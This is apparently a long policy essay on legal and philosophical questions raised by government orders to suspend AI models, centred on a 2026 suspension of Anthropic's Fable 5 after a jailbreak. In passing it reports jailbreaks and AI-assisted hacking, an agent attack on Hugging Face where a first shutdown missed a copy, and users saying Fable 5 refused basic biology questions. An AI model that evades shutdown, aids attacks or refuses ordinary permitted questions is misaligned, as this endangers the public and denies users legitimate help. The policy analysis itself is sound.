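The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in many civil cases. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use its own internal judges to impose fines for fraud. The Court reasoned that fines are a punishment, which ordinary courts have historically imposed, and that the charge closely resembled an old common-law claim.

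The Court clarified the rule in June 2026, after the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined AT&T about $57 million for mishandling customers' location data. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the Court upheld the procedure 8–1 because the FCC's order did not force AT&T to pay. If a company refuses to pay, the government must prove the case from scratch in a trial where the company can have a jury.

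If Homeland Security could collect fines under the AI Kill Switch Act without a trial, a developer could cite *Jarkesy* to demand a jury trial. The government could respond that ignoring a shutdown order has no common-law equivalent, and the Supreme Court has sometimes let agencies decide such cases. Congress could avoid the dispute by copying the FCC's procedure. Export penalties are less vulnerable to this challenge because foreign commerce is a traditional exception to the jury right.

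The right to a jury protects a developer against financial penalties, but it would not delay an order to shut down a system or keep it off the market. Judges have historically issued orders to do or stop something without a jury.

### Searches of companies in Europe

European law on company searches grew mainly out of raids on suspected cartels. In *Hoechst* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice held that the right to respect for the home did not cover business premises, and that companies were protected only against arbitrary or disproportionate interference. The European Court of Human Rights, a separate court that applies the European Convention on Human Rights, went further in *Colas Est* (2002), holding that a company's offices can count as its "home". French inspectors had raided 56 construction companies and taken thousands of documents without a judge's permission, and the court found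 that France had given the companies too little protection.

Later that year, in *Roquette Frères*, the Court of Justice took account of this ruling. It allowed national judges a limited check on the European Commission's searches, and the same check now applies to AI Office inspections. The Commission has to explain its suspicions to the judge, but the judge cannot demand its whole file.

Europe still doesn't always require a warrant. In *Deutsche Bahn* (2015), the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission could search the German railway company without a judge's prior permission, because EU courts could fully review the search afterwards. But the Commission had told its inspectors beforehand about a second suspicion that its written decision did not cover. The Court therefore annulled two later inspection decisions, because inspectors may not use one investigation as a pretext to look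 for evidence in another.

The general limit on these powers is proportionality, which courts usually apply in steps. Suppose the Commission had ordered Fable 5 off the European market because of the jailbreak found in June. A court would first ask whether the order had a legitimate aim, and preventing cyberattacks plainly qualifies. It would then ask whether the order was suitable for that aim. Anthropic could argue that it wasn't, because other models could produce the same attack code. The order would also have to be necessary, meaning that no milder measure would work as well. A new classifier might have been such a measure if Anthropic could have added it quickly enough. Finally, the court would weigh the order's benefits against the harm to Anthropic and its users. EU courts often give regulators considerable discretion on technical questions, so a company usually has to show a clear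 error or an obvious alternative to win.

### Inspectors ask for the weights

If federal inspectors arrived unannounced at the California office of Heron's developer and demanded a copy of the model's weights, the staff could refuse to let them in without a warrant. The agency would need a law that authorises the inspection, plus either a judge's warrant or a demand that the company could challenge before facing a penalty. According to Inside Privacy's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Ordinance Authorizing Warrantless Searches of Hotel Records*, *Patel* allows police to seize a hotel register during such a challenge if they reasonably suspect that the owner will tamper with it. By analogy, inspectors might be able to secure Heron's servers until a judge decided.

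The developer should then object to the copying itself, because inspectors could test Heron on the company's own servers, and a stolen copy would be worth far more to a criminal than a hotel register. A careful judge might allow testing on site, or allow a copy only if it is kept on an isolated government computer and destroyed by a set date. If Congress made AI a closely regulated industry, the inspectors might not need a warrant, but the law would still have to define what they could take.

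Suppose the Commission's inspectors arrive at the developer's Dublin office, where the weights are stored on a server. They could enter the office and copy records to investigate Heron's chatbot, but the AI Act does not expressly let them do so to investigate the model itself. Whether weights count as "records" is unsettled. The inspectors would need a written decision stating what they were investigating, and a judge's permission if Irish law required it.

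The developer could ask the EU courts to annul the decision afterwards, arguing that access on site would have been enough. If the developer won, the Commission generally couldn't use what it had found. But a ruling can't undo a leak of the weights, so the developer would do better to seek an urgent suspension before they left the building.

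## Does pausing or restricting a model reduce the danger?

An order to pause or restrict a model reduces a danger only if it reaches the people or systems that create that danger, so an order that survives every legal challenge can still protect nobody. Few researchers have measured whether such orders work. The best evidence comes from Italy's 2023 ChatGPT ban and the 18-day suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, though nobody designed either as a test.

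### What an order leaves running

A ban on public access doesn't affect the developer's own use of a model. It would have done little to stop the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents ran mainly on a research model that no customer could use.

An order against one model leaves competing models on sale. The June order didn't apply to OpenAI's leading models, although The Irish Times reported that they had shown comparable abilities. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 also stayed available, so both customers and attackers could switch to it the same evening.

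A national ban does not stop foreign providers from operating. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that Britain's AISI tested two leading Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, on hacking tasks and found that they perform like American models released four to seven months earlier. If the gap stays that size, stopping an American model keeps its abilities scarce only for months.

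No order can recall weights that people have already downloaded, and the models they can download keep improving. On 16 July, two weeks after Fable 5 returned, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the British and American government institutes tested the model in a simulated attack on a company's network. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed all 32 steps once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times.

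The institutes also gave the models 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The best closed models could use about 20 of them to run code of their own choosing, while Kimi K3 could use none. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less out of them. Restricting the best closed models therefore still keeps a valuable capability from attackers, but the benefit shrinks as open models catch up.

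### What happened when Italy blocked ChatGPT

Programmers in Italy suddenly lost access to ChatGPT in 2023, while those in neighbouring countries kept it. Economists could compare the two groups' work because much of it is public on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code.

In April 2023, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported that Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days after Italy banned ChatGPT. Output here means the likelihood that a programmer published a finished version of some software on a given day. Among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, about 2.4% did so on a typical day, and the ban cut this by 1.2 percentage points. The effect had disappeared by the third working day. Broader measures of the same programmers' activity showed no clear change, nor did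 any measure for programmers who listed no organisation.

The two economists, Kreitmeir and Raschky, later replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a larger study of more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They compared the four working days before the ban with the four after it took effect and found no significant overall effect on output. People with newer accounts produced slightly more, and project owners accepted more of their changes. ChatGPT may have been giving beginners faulty code or distracting them. Experienced users, however, resolved fewer reported problems.

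Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, including the four weeks of the ban. They measured how much users did, whereas the 2024 study mainly recorded whether users did anything on a given day. Productivity in Italy fell by an average of 6.4% during the ban and then recovered, but the weekly estimates varied and showed a statistically clear drop only in the first and fourth weeks.

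Together, the studies suggest that Italy's ban did modest harm, which could easily go undetected in a four-day window. ChatGPT was only four months old at the time, so the studies are a poor guide to how much harm a similar ban would do now. They also didn't measure whether the ban made Italians' personal data safer, which was its purpose.

Italians quickly looked for ways round the block. On the first working day, Google's index of Italian searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, rose by 52 percentage points. Over the week, about 9% more Italians connected to Tor, a network that conceals where its users are, through unlisted entry points. Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily figures for actual VPN use, and Bonabi and colleagues concluded that evasion was too limited to change their results much.

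Long-standing blocks may work even less well. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) used a classifier to detect signs of ChatGPT in scientific preprints. By August 2023, ChatGPT use was 7.7% higher in countries where OpenAI didn't offer the service, including China and Russia. Scientists who write in a foreign language have more reason to use ChatGPT, so the study also compared Asian countries where English is not an official language, and found the same pattern. The blocks may still have reduced use, but hackers have at least as much reason to get around them as scientists do.

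Switching a model off also doesn't undo what people have already built with it. *AIDA* (2026) recorded 709 disruptions at 17 AI providers and compared them with automated trading on the Ethereum blockchain. During OpenAI's outages, traders created about a third fewer trading programs, but the programs already running traded as usual. An attacker who had used Fable 5 to write a hacking tool before 12 June could similarly have kept using the tool.

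### What the June suspension achieved

The June order was much harder to evade than Italy's because Anthropic switched the models off entirely, so nobody could reach them through a VPN. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, pointed out that the order as written would have been much weaker. If Anthropic had been able to admit only Americans, any of them could have passed the model's answers to a foreigner.

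The suspension also led Anthropic to repair the fault. Security experts had told The Irish Times that such a repair would take weeks, and Anthropic had a new classifier in place within 18 days. CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the controls ended, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quoted Lutnick as saying his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The government can fairly argue that a company repairs a fault faster when its best product is offline, and that nobody could exploit the fault in the meantime.

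But the classifier targets only one technique, and the same experts warned that new jailbreaks might follow. The classifier also made the model less useful. Anthropic now sends some security questions and routine coding tasks to the weaker Opus 4.8, and some users complained that Fable 5 had begun refusing basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

Critics say the suspension protected nobody because other models could do the same thing. R Street Institute wrote that the jailbreak also worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's own tests also suggested that other models could do the same. This objection is strong for the flaws in Amazon's report but weaker for hacking in general. ExploitBench, the test that includes the V8 flaws, measures how well a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. According to figures Mosk collected, Mythos Preview, an earlier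 model of the same class as Fable 5, scored 57.2 on it, against 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Opus 4.8. A jailbreak that opened up everything Fable 5 could do would have given attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere, but officials have not shown that this one did.

### What defenders lost

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told The Irish Times that the order cut off foreign governments just when allies were supposed to be using the model for cyber defence. Mosk's study provides the best measure of the value of such access, although it doesn't examine the suspension. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a group of large American organisations so they could search their own and open-source software for flaws. Mosk compared 13 of them with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they published,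 an increase of about 36 per firm each month, and took no longer to fix them.

If those 13 firms had lost the whole benefit for 18 days, they would have published roughly 280 fewer flaws in that time. The real loss was probably smaller. The order named Mythos 5, and Anthropic said its other models remained available, so the firms may have kept access to Mythos Preview. They could also have found some of the same flaws in July.

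The number of attacks the extra work prevents is less clear. The share of published flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, but the number they exploited didn't change. Defenders were finding more flaws, but many may have been ones that attackers would not have found soon. The comparison is also limited because Anthropic chose the firms and Chinese firms follow different disclosure rules.

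Nobody can tell from this one case how much danger the suspension removed. If no criminal used the jailbreak, the shutdown may have prevented it, or criminals may have found it easy to use another model or had no interest. Anthropic might have trained the classifier just as quickly with the models online. A better test would compare attempted misuse, including on rival models, before and after several such orders, but only the developers have records of those attempts.

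### Side effects and benefits beyond the model

A suspension also affects services that other companies have built on the model, and some of those companies' customers may not know that they depend on it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents that called the suspended models, since some software switches to the newest model automatically. A company that moves to a substitute may have to repeat its testing and check what it has promised its customers. Woodward and Rogoyski add that ordinary plans for a supplier's failure didn't cover this case, because Anthropic could not lawfully restore the service.

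Researchers might also become less willing to report flaws. Amazon's staff told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and the resulting shutdown took the model away from Amazon's own cloud customers. Another company in that position might not report the flaw. No study appears to have measured this effect, but Mosk shows that researchers respond to incentives. When firms with Mythos Preview began finding more of their own flaws, outside researchers who had specialised in those firms' code moved much of their effort elsewhere. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software commonly give the vendor 90 days to prepare a fix before publishing. A much shorter period for AI, with officials informed from the start, would give a developer a chance to fix a flaw before anyone considers a shutdown.

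Customers abroad may also look for suppliers that Washington can't switch off. CEPA's *Mythos Danger False Alarm* argues that European and Asian customers are already doing so, and that the ban made open-weight models more attractive. Price must explain part of any such shift, since CEPA also describes the Chinese alternatives as cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny access to GPS in a crisis, and Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. If AI customers behave the same way, each government order will make the next one less effective. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude on the website Lawfare that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading but that domestic rules can still work.

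A credible threat of suspension can make other developers more careful. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's promise to report jailbreaks quickly are consistent with this. But not every developer became more open, since Google kept its model's break-ins quiet until September. Deterrence also needs a standard that companies can meet. Fable 5 had reportedly passed the government's own tests, so a rival could not easily tell what Anthropic should have done differently.

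### Measures short of a full stop

A developer or regulator can often reduce a danger without switching the whole model off.

| Measure | Better than a full stop when | Fails when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow the service | The harm depends on a large number of requests | One answer is enough to cause harm |
| Disable one function | Only one kind of task is dangerous and filters can recognise it | The jailbreak also gets past the filter |
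| Admit verified users only | Defenders need the model and the developer can check who they are | A user passes on the answers, or a thief takes over an account |
| Return to an earlier model | The danger comes from the new model's extra ability | The earlier model can do the same thing |

Slowing a service helps against attacks that need many requests. In 2025, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding agent against about 30 organisations, and the agent did 80–90% of the tactical work. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre put the cost of one full attempt at a simulated attack on a company at about £65. A cap on requests makes such a campaign slower and more expensive, though attackers can open more accounts. It would not help against someone who needs only one answer, such as a recipe for a poison.

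Verifying customers takes time, so a developer that does it before an emergency gives officials an alternative to shutting everyone out. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in 90 minutes, but it already knew the few partners who had Mythos 5. But people outside the approved group, including independent security researchers, lose a tool that their larger competitors keep.

A full stop is better when nobody yet understands the fault, an attack is under way, or the system is acting outside its developer's control. The stop must then cover internal use. Somebody also has to check that it worked, because a first shutdown can miss a copy, as OpenAI's did after the Hugging Face attack.

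During the June suspension, most of Anthropic's customers could still use an earlier model, Opus 4.8. The suspension was far harsher for the Mythos 5 partners and for Anthropic's foreign engineers, who needed access to do defensive work or help with the repair. On the public evidence, the order of 12 June would have been better if it had exempted the engineers and approved organisations, as the partial relief of 26 June later did. That would have kept the jailbroken model away from the public without stopping so much of the work that makes software safer. Officials could answer that they needed time to decide whom to trust with a model that had even fewer safeguards, which might justify a delay of a few days but hardly one of two weeks.

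## What makes an intervention legitimate?

Whether someone has the right to intervene is a separate question from whether the intervention is wise or lawful. If armed volunteers broke into a data centre and switched off a model days before it would have caused a disaster, they would have made a good choice but had no right to make it for everyone else. A legislature with a clear mandate could ban a harmless model. An official might lawfully and wisely stop a dangerous model under an old statute whose wording happens to cover it, but if no legislator meant to give him that decision, people could still fairly question his authority over AI.

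Legitimacy is what gives a body the right to rule on a matter. No court settled whether the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was lawful, and there is little evidence on whether it was wise. Its legitimacy is somewhat easier to judge because it depends in large part on how officials made the decision.

### The right to rule and public acceptance

The sociologist Max Weber called a regime legitimate if its people believed in its authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), he thought this belief could come from tradition, faith in a leader or trust in the law. Philosophers more often use the word for an actual right to rule, which a dictator could lack even if propaganda persuaded the whole country to accept him.

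Acceptance still matters to a regulator, because companies and the public will resist decisions they don't trust. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) links this trust to whether people can see who made a decision, understand the reasons and expect somebody credible to review it. The June order did badly on all three. The public learned of it from Anthropic, the letter didn't explain the danger, and no independent body was due to re-examine it.

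### Four accounts of the right to decide

The most familiar account is that some people may govern others because those others have authorised them democratically, through elections and laws. An AI regulator would need a mandate from a legislature that covered the kind of decision it was making. Seth Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that nobody earns a right to power just by using it well. He asks what the power is for, how its holders use it and who they are. A very good purpose can sometimes outweigh bad answers to the other two questions, but only if less objectionable methods couldn't achieve something comparable.

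The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that authority depends on serving those subject to it. In his view, officials have authority over a company if it will act better on the reasons it already has by following their instructions than by relying on its own judgment. A developer already has a strong reason not to help attackers. If officials know from intelligence reports which attackers are active, the developer will probably do better by following their instructions. If the officials misunderstand how the developer's model works, it may do worse, and they would lack authority on that point. *The Service Conception* describes a further condition, that getting the decision right must matter more than making it oneself. Choosing a spouse fails this condition, but a decision that endangers strangers would normally meet it.

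Raz's account fits awkwardly with democracy, since a brilliant, unelected adviser might pass his test more easily than a parliament. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the test does not capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz acknowledged that many people had found his account implausible, but he defended a modified version.

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller concentrated on the form that law takes. Jeremy Waldron, another legal philosopher, lists Fuller's eight principles as generality, publicity, prospectivity, intelligibility, consistency, practicability, stability, and congruence, which means that officials act in line with the rules they have announced. A regulator could meet these principles by publishing in advance what makes a model too dangerous and then holding every developer to that threshold. But it could do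 this without listening to any developer, so Waldron wants a matching list of procedures, such as hearings where people can examine the evidence against them.

A fourth account requires those in power to give public reasons. Lazar imagines a town that secretly appoints 100 residents as litter constables and keeps no record of their names. When one of them tells a passer-by to pick up some rubbish, she cannot know whether he is a constable or a bossy neighbour. Lazar concludes that the town has not given its constables any authority. He thinks any reasonably competent citizen should be able to find out whether those in power have the right to act and are staying within their limits. An AI regulator would therefore have to explain its decisions to the public as well as to the company.

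### Seven tests for a state or a company

These accounts suggest seven tests for a decision to stop a model. A democratic mandate must exist before officials act, and Fuller's principles require general rules. The hearings Waldron describes are of little use unless officials disclose their evidence. Raz's account requires a competent decision-maker. The decision-maker should also be impartial, since an expert with a stake in the result may judge worse than an outsider without one. Lazar would limit power to the minimum its purpose needs, so the measure must be proportionate. He wants the people affected to be able to challenge it, so it must be open to review. He also argues that the public must be able to withdraw its authorisation. An end date helps because officials must justify the measure again to keep it.

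Companies also make decisions for people who never authorised them. During the COVID-19 pandemic, health authorities wanted smartphones to help trace infected people's contacts. Apple and Google chose a system that protected privacy but could not assist human contact tracers. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) argues that democratic governments should have made that choice, even if the companies balanced privacy and health correctly. A developer that releases a risky model similarly decides how much danger strangers will face.

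| Test | The June order | Anthropic's release of Fable 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authorised in advance | Disputed, because Congress may not have meant export law to cover the use of a model | No law required permission, and the public had not agreed to the risk |
| General rules | No, one letter to one company | Partly, because Anthropic published its policy but could change it |
| Evidence disclosed | No | Partly, because Anthropic summarised its tests |
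| Competent and impartial decision | Unclear, because officials did not publish their evaluation | Competent, but Anthropic stood to profit |
| Proportionate measure | Doubtful, because it covered even Anthropic's foreign engineers | Arguably, because Fable 5 had strong safeguards |
| Review | Very limited | No routine outside review |
| End date | No, it applied until further notice | No, but Anthropic could withdraw the model |

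The release does better on evidence and proportionality. Outside testers had attacked Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and Anthropic had begun keeping customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, although this made the product less attractive to some customers. Its weakest point is impartiality. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and was in a close race with OpenAI, so it had good commercial reasons to judge its own safeguards favourably.

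The test of advance authorisation is stricter for a state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) explains that private citizens may do anything the law doesn't forbid, whereas officials may need express legal permission for whatever they do. Anthropic therefore broke no rule by releasing Fable 5 without asking permission. But this presumption of liberty is easier to defend for choices that mainly affect the person making them, and a frontier model can injure people who have never used it. That is a good reason for Congress to regulate releases, but it doesn't entitle officials to impose restrictions that Congress hasn't authorised.

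A company's decision can also fail the tests more badly than this one did. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights, no reviewer could have reversed the decision, and an end date would have had no effect.

### What the order's critics and defenders said

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, judged the order by principles close to Fuller's. It objected that Anthropic, rather than the government, had announced a decision that could affect millions of people. Cato also doubted that export law applied to AI models, and complained that nobody in the industry had expected the order. It argued that the government should also have written to the developers of any other models with similar hacking abilities.

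Most of these points are sound, but Cato's complaint about surprise needs qualifying. The order only restricted access from then on, whereas a retroactive order would have punished Anthropic for conduct that was lawful at the time. The order was still a good example of what John Locke called rule by "extemporary Arbitrary Decrees", where people cannot plan because the ruler makes up the rules as he goes along.

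R Street Institute said the order departed sharply from the administration's own policy. President Trump had dropped a plan for a 90-day government review of new models after industry leaders objected, and his executive order of 2 June ruled out mandatory clearance. Ten days later, R Street argued, the government imposed mandatory clearance on one company with even less process. It warned that any later administration could use the same tool against a company it found inconvenient.

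Supporters of stricter regulation also objected. According to Japan Today, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, said such decisions should not be made "impulsively" or be subject to "political favoritism". Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, argued that a functioning administration would have asked for more tests or safeguards before the release. The government had tested Fable 5 beforehand, so Murphy's approach might not have caught this jailbreak, but it would have given Anthropic a chance to respond before the release, when it did not yet risk losing the model's customers.

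In *Leviathan Waking* (2026), Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, blamed both sides. He imagined a country with a large drug industry but no drug regulator, where a company releases a valuable medicine without using the government's new voluntary review. When a few patients end up in hospital, officials ban the drug indefinitely, and nobody can tell whether they want a safer drug or an apology. Ball thought the United States had likewise swung within weeks from far too little control to far too much.

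Ball's comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because the company had let government testers attack its safeguards before the launch and the formal review process did not exist yet. But he was right that the public could not tell what officials had asked for or why the company had resisted.

David Sacks, by then co-chair of a White House advisory council, defended the substance of the order. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he accused Anthropic of inconsistency for lobbying for Mythos to be regulated as a cyber weapon and then keeping a jailbroken version on sale. He wrote that the administration wanted to lift the order once Anthropic fixed the flaw.

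The investor Marc Andreessen also defended the order. Ball accused him and Sacks of intellectual dishonesty because both had fiercely criticised the Biden administration's attempts to regulate AI. Even if the accusation is true, it doesn't show that the order was wrong.

Some observers thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by warning for years that advanced models were dangerous. Two days before the order, Amodei had argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should be able to block a model. But he wanted that power limited to four named kinds of risk, with outside tests and protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Sacks's charge of inconsistency is fair about the danger, since a company that calls its model a potential weapon should expect officials to react strongly to a jailbreak. It doesn't rebut Anthropic's complaint about the procedure,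 because Amodei had asked for a different procedure.

Anthropic also argued that a rule strict enough to justify this order would stop nearly every new model, because narrow jailbreaks work on all of them. The government could reply that Fable 5's unusual abilities made even a narrow jailbreak more dangerous. To treat other companies fairly, the government would then need to publish the level of ability at which the stricter rule begins.

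### Was it retaliation?

Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court when it received the order, and the government left comparable models from Anthropic's rivals alone. Rozenshtein reports that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the order as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. These facts make the charge of retaliation plausible.

They don't prove that the order was meant as punishment, though. Hegseth ran a different department from the one that issued the order. Sacks denied any link with the earlier disputes, and the Commerce Department restored both models soon after Anthropic trained a new classifier. A government determined to punish the company could have kept the models offline much longer.

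An unnamed source told Semafor that officials had also acted partly out of worry that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos (*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). That would help explain why the Commerce Department cited a regulation about foreign military intelligence. But Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak, and a classifier designed to block one jailbreak would not obviously have solved that problem.

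The public therefore knows of three possible motives for the officials' action but has no official document to help choose between them. By Lazar's standard, that is a defect even if the officials acted in good faith, because citizens can't tell whether the action was a security measure or a political punishment. A published threshold applied to every developer would have protected Anthropic from political punishment and honest officials from being accused of it.

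Defenders of the order can reply that this was an emergency, and during an attack officials may reasonably act first and explain later. But Sacks also says that officials asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model and that Amodei refused. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, likewise reported that Amodei had resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily. If so, officials tried a milder measure first, which counts in their favour. It also weakens the emergency excuse, because officials who had time to make a request and get an answer probably had time to write a page of reasons.

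An emergency also becomes a weaker excuse as time passes. Anthropic's staff met officials on 15 June, three days after the order. Even if the most sensitive evidence had to stay secret, the Commerce Department could have published a summary that week and shown the rest to a judge.

### Captured regulators and interested states

A regulator established by law can still be unfair, because the companies it regulates may come to control it, a problem known as regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and those companies know far more than officials do. Lawmakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to experts, many of whom work for companies with an interest in the answer.

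*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes regulating the leading companies rather than individual models, and calls capture a crucial problem for that approach. When a rule covers only a handful of companies, each has a strong reason to influence it.

In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025). Anthropic did support new state laws and may benefit from rules that smaller rivals find expensive to follow. But eight months later the Commerce Department took its best products offline, so Anthropic had plainly not captured that regulator.

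A company can also try to influence a single order. Amazon, whose researchers found the jailbreak, was an investor in Anthropic, its supplier and one of its sales channels. Nothing public suggests that Amazon acted in bad faith, and its interests conflicted with one another. Officials should still record who asked them to act and what that person or company stood to gain, so that a reviewer can consider this.

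Politicians can also misuse a regulator. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for licensing and similar controls, warned that "narrow political interests" and corrupt or authoritarian governments could abuse the power to stop models. The danger is greater when the state wants to use the technology itself. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, including some that Anthropic refused to support. A government that can shut down a company's products can put strong pressure on the company to reverse such a refusal.

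Amodei's June essay describes how a government could use an automated army to carry out unlawful orders that human soldiers would refuse, and use AI to work out intimate details of every citizen's life from widely available information. A state that stops the public from using a model but keeps using it may reduce the danger from criminals while increasing the danger from the state itself. The official who can stop a model should therefore not work for the department that wants to buy it, and an order to stop using a model should not require the company to hand it over to the government.

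Even a useful concession can look suspicious if the government doesn't keep its testers separate from its military buyers. When the June controls ended, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models with abilities relevant to national security. Testers need this access, but it could also give the buyers an early look at a product.

### Officials without expertise and experts without votes

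Amodei's essay also repeats an old objection to regulation, that officials often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs. Some security specialists thought this had happened in June. According to the Cato Institute, Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, said the information in Amazon's demonstration was far more useful to defenders than to attackers. *On Fable and Export Controls*, by AI Village, a community of security specialists, argued that the order was harming software security and that export policy needed a sound technical basis.

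The Commerce Department says it relied on its own evaluation, which may have contained evidence these specialists never saw. But on Raz's account, officials have authority over a technical question only if following their judgment gives better results than following the developer's. The department could support its claim to that authority by publishing the evaluation or letting independent experts check it.

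Handing the whole decision to experts would be a problem, because nobody elected them and their knowledge can't settle how much risk people should accept. Two engineers might agree that a model has a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster and still disagree about whether to release it. A legislature can set the acceptable level of risk, experts can estimate whether a model exceeds it, and an official or judge who is accountable for the decision can give the final order. The EU already separates some of these roles. Its scientific panel can raise an alert about a model, but only the Commission can act on it.

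Having legislators set the risk threshold and experts estimate the risk is an imperfect division, because experts often choose which risks to measure and legislators may write a threshold too vague to apply. But voters can see whom to blame if the threshold is too lax, and other scientists can check the experts' estimate.

### Obeying an order that seems mistaken

Philosophers disagree about whether legitimate authority always creates a moral duty to obey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on legitimacy notes that, on some views, a state may be entitled to give a command that nobody is obliged to follow. The encyclopedia's article on the rule of law describes the more common expectation that citizens accept legal decisions about their duties even when they disagree.

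Orders to stop exist partly because a developer may be too confident in its own model, so that confidence is a poor reason to ignore an order. If developers obeyed only the orders they agreed with, the orders would stop only developers that were willing to stop anyway.

Despite this duty, a company may refuse an instruction that the official plainly has no power to give, such as an order from the Pentagon to close a rival's website. It also has a stronger case for refusing to do something harmful than for refusing to stop. An engineer told to help build an unlawful surveillance system would be taking part in the wrongdoing, while one told to switch off a chatbot usually would not. If switching off a system would leave a hospital unprotected, the company should ask at once for an exemption and explain the danger.

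An informal request creates no legal duty, so if Amodei did refuse to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, he was entitled to. But a company that refuses should explain why in writing and offer an alternative, such as disabling the affected function for a few days, because it can't later complain that it had no chance to act voluntarily.

A company can comply with a binding order and still contest it. It can demand written reasons, propose a narrower measure, publish whatever evidence the law allows and ask a court to urgently suspend the order. It should not secretly keep the model running or move the weights abroad. Anthropic complied within hours, disagreed in public and tested rival models to support its case, but it did not sue.

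Anthropic's decision not to sue doesn't mean it accepted the government's right to issue the order. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May, and a long lawsuit could have delayed the return of its best models just as it prepared to sell shares. Many companies in that position would settle even if they expected to win. But the settlement left the government's legal claim untested, and the next developer to receive such an order may have far less money to fight it.

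## How does the position of a firm differ from that of a state?

Anthropic had to obey the Commerce Department in June because it is an American company. If a Chinese government laboratory had trained the same model, no American official could have ordered the laboratory to do anything, however dangerous the model was. Because this difference depends on who owns the model, custom alone is not enough to justify it.

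### Consent and immunity

A company exists because a state has registered it. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, and American law determines what it may own, who runs it and when officials may search its offices. It has rights against inspectors, but it can't refuse an inspection simply because it never agreed to one.

States, unlike firms, start with legal protection from outside interference. Article 2 of the United Nations Charter recognises the "sovereign equality" of all members, so Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same basic legal status as China. The article also forbids members to use force against each other and generally bars the UN from intervening in their domestic affairs.

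The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, applied these principles in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), after the United States had armed rebels and mined Nicaraguan harbours. It held that one state may not coerce another over matters the other may decide freely, such as its political and economic system. It also dismissed American complaints about Nicaragua's military build-up, because no rule limits a state's armaments unless that state has accepted the rule. By the same reasoning, a government does not need anyone's permission to train a military AI model.

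States also have immunity in foreign courts. In *The Schooner Exchange v. McFaddon* (1812), two Americans claimed that a French warship in Philadelphia was their merchant ship, which Napoleon's officers had seized. The US Supreme Court held that American courts had no jurisdiction over the ship. Most countries have since narrowed this immunity to exclude ordinary trade. A customer in Paris could therefore usually sue a foreign state-owned laboratory over a chatbot it sold her, but a French judge could not order that state's army to switch off a military model.

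The UN Security Council can override a state's refusal. A state that signs an ordinary treaty can say it is exercising its sovereignty, since it chose to be bound. David Luban's *R2H and the Prospects For Peace* (2018) explains why the UN Charter is different. Article 25 obliges members to carry out the Council's decisions, including future ones they may dislike, and Article 103 puts Charter duties above those in any other treaty. Under Chapter VII, once the Council finds a threat to international peace, it can impose sanctions or authorise force without the target's consent. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council required every state to enact a detailed list of anti-terrorism measures.

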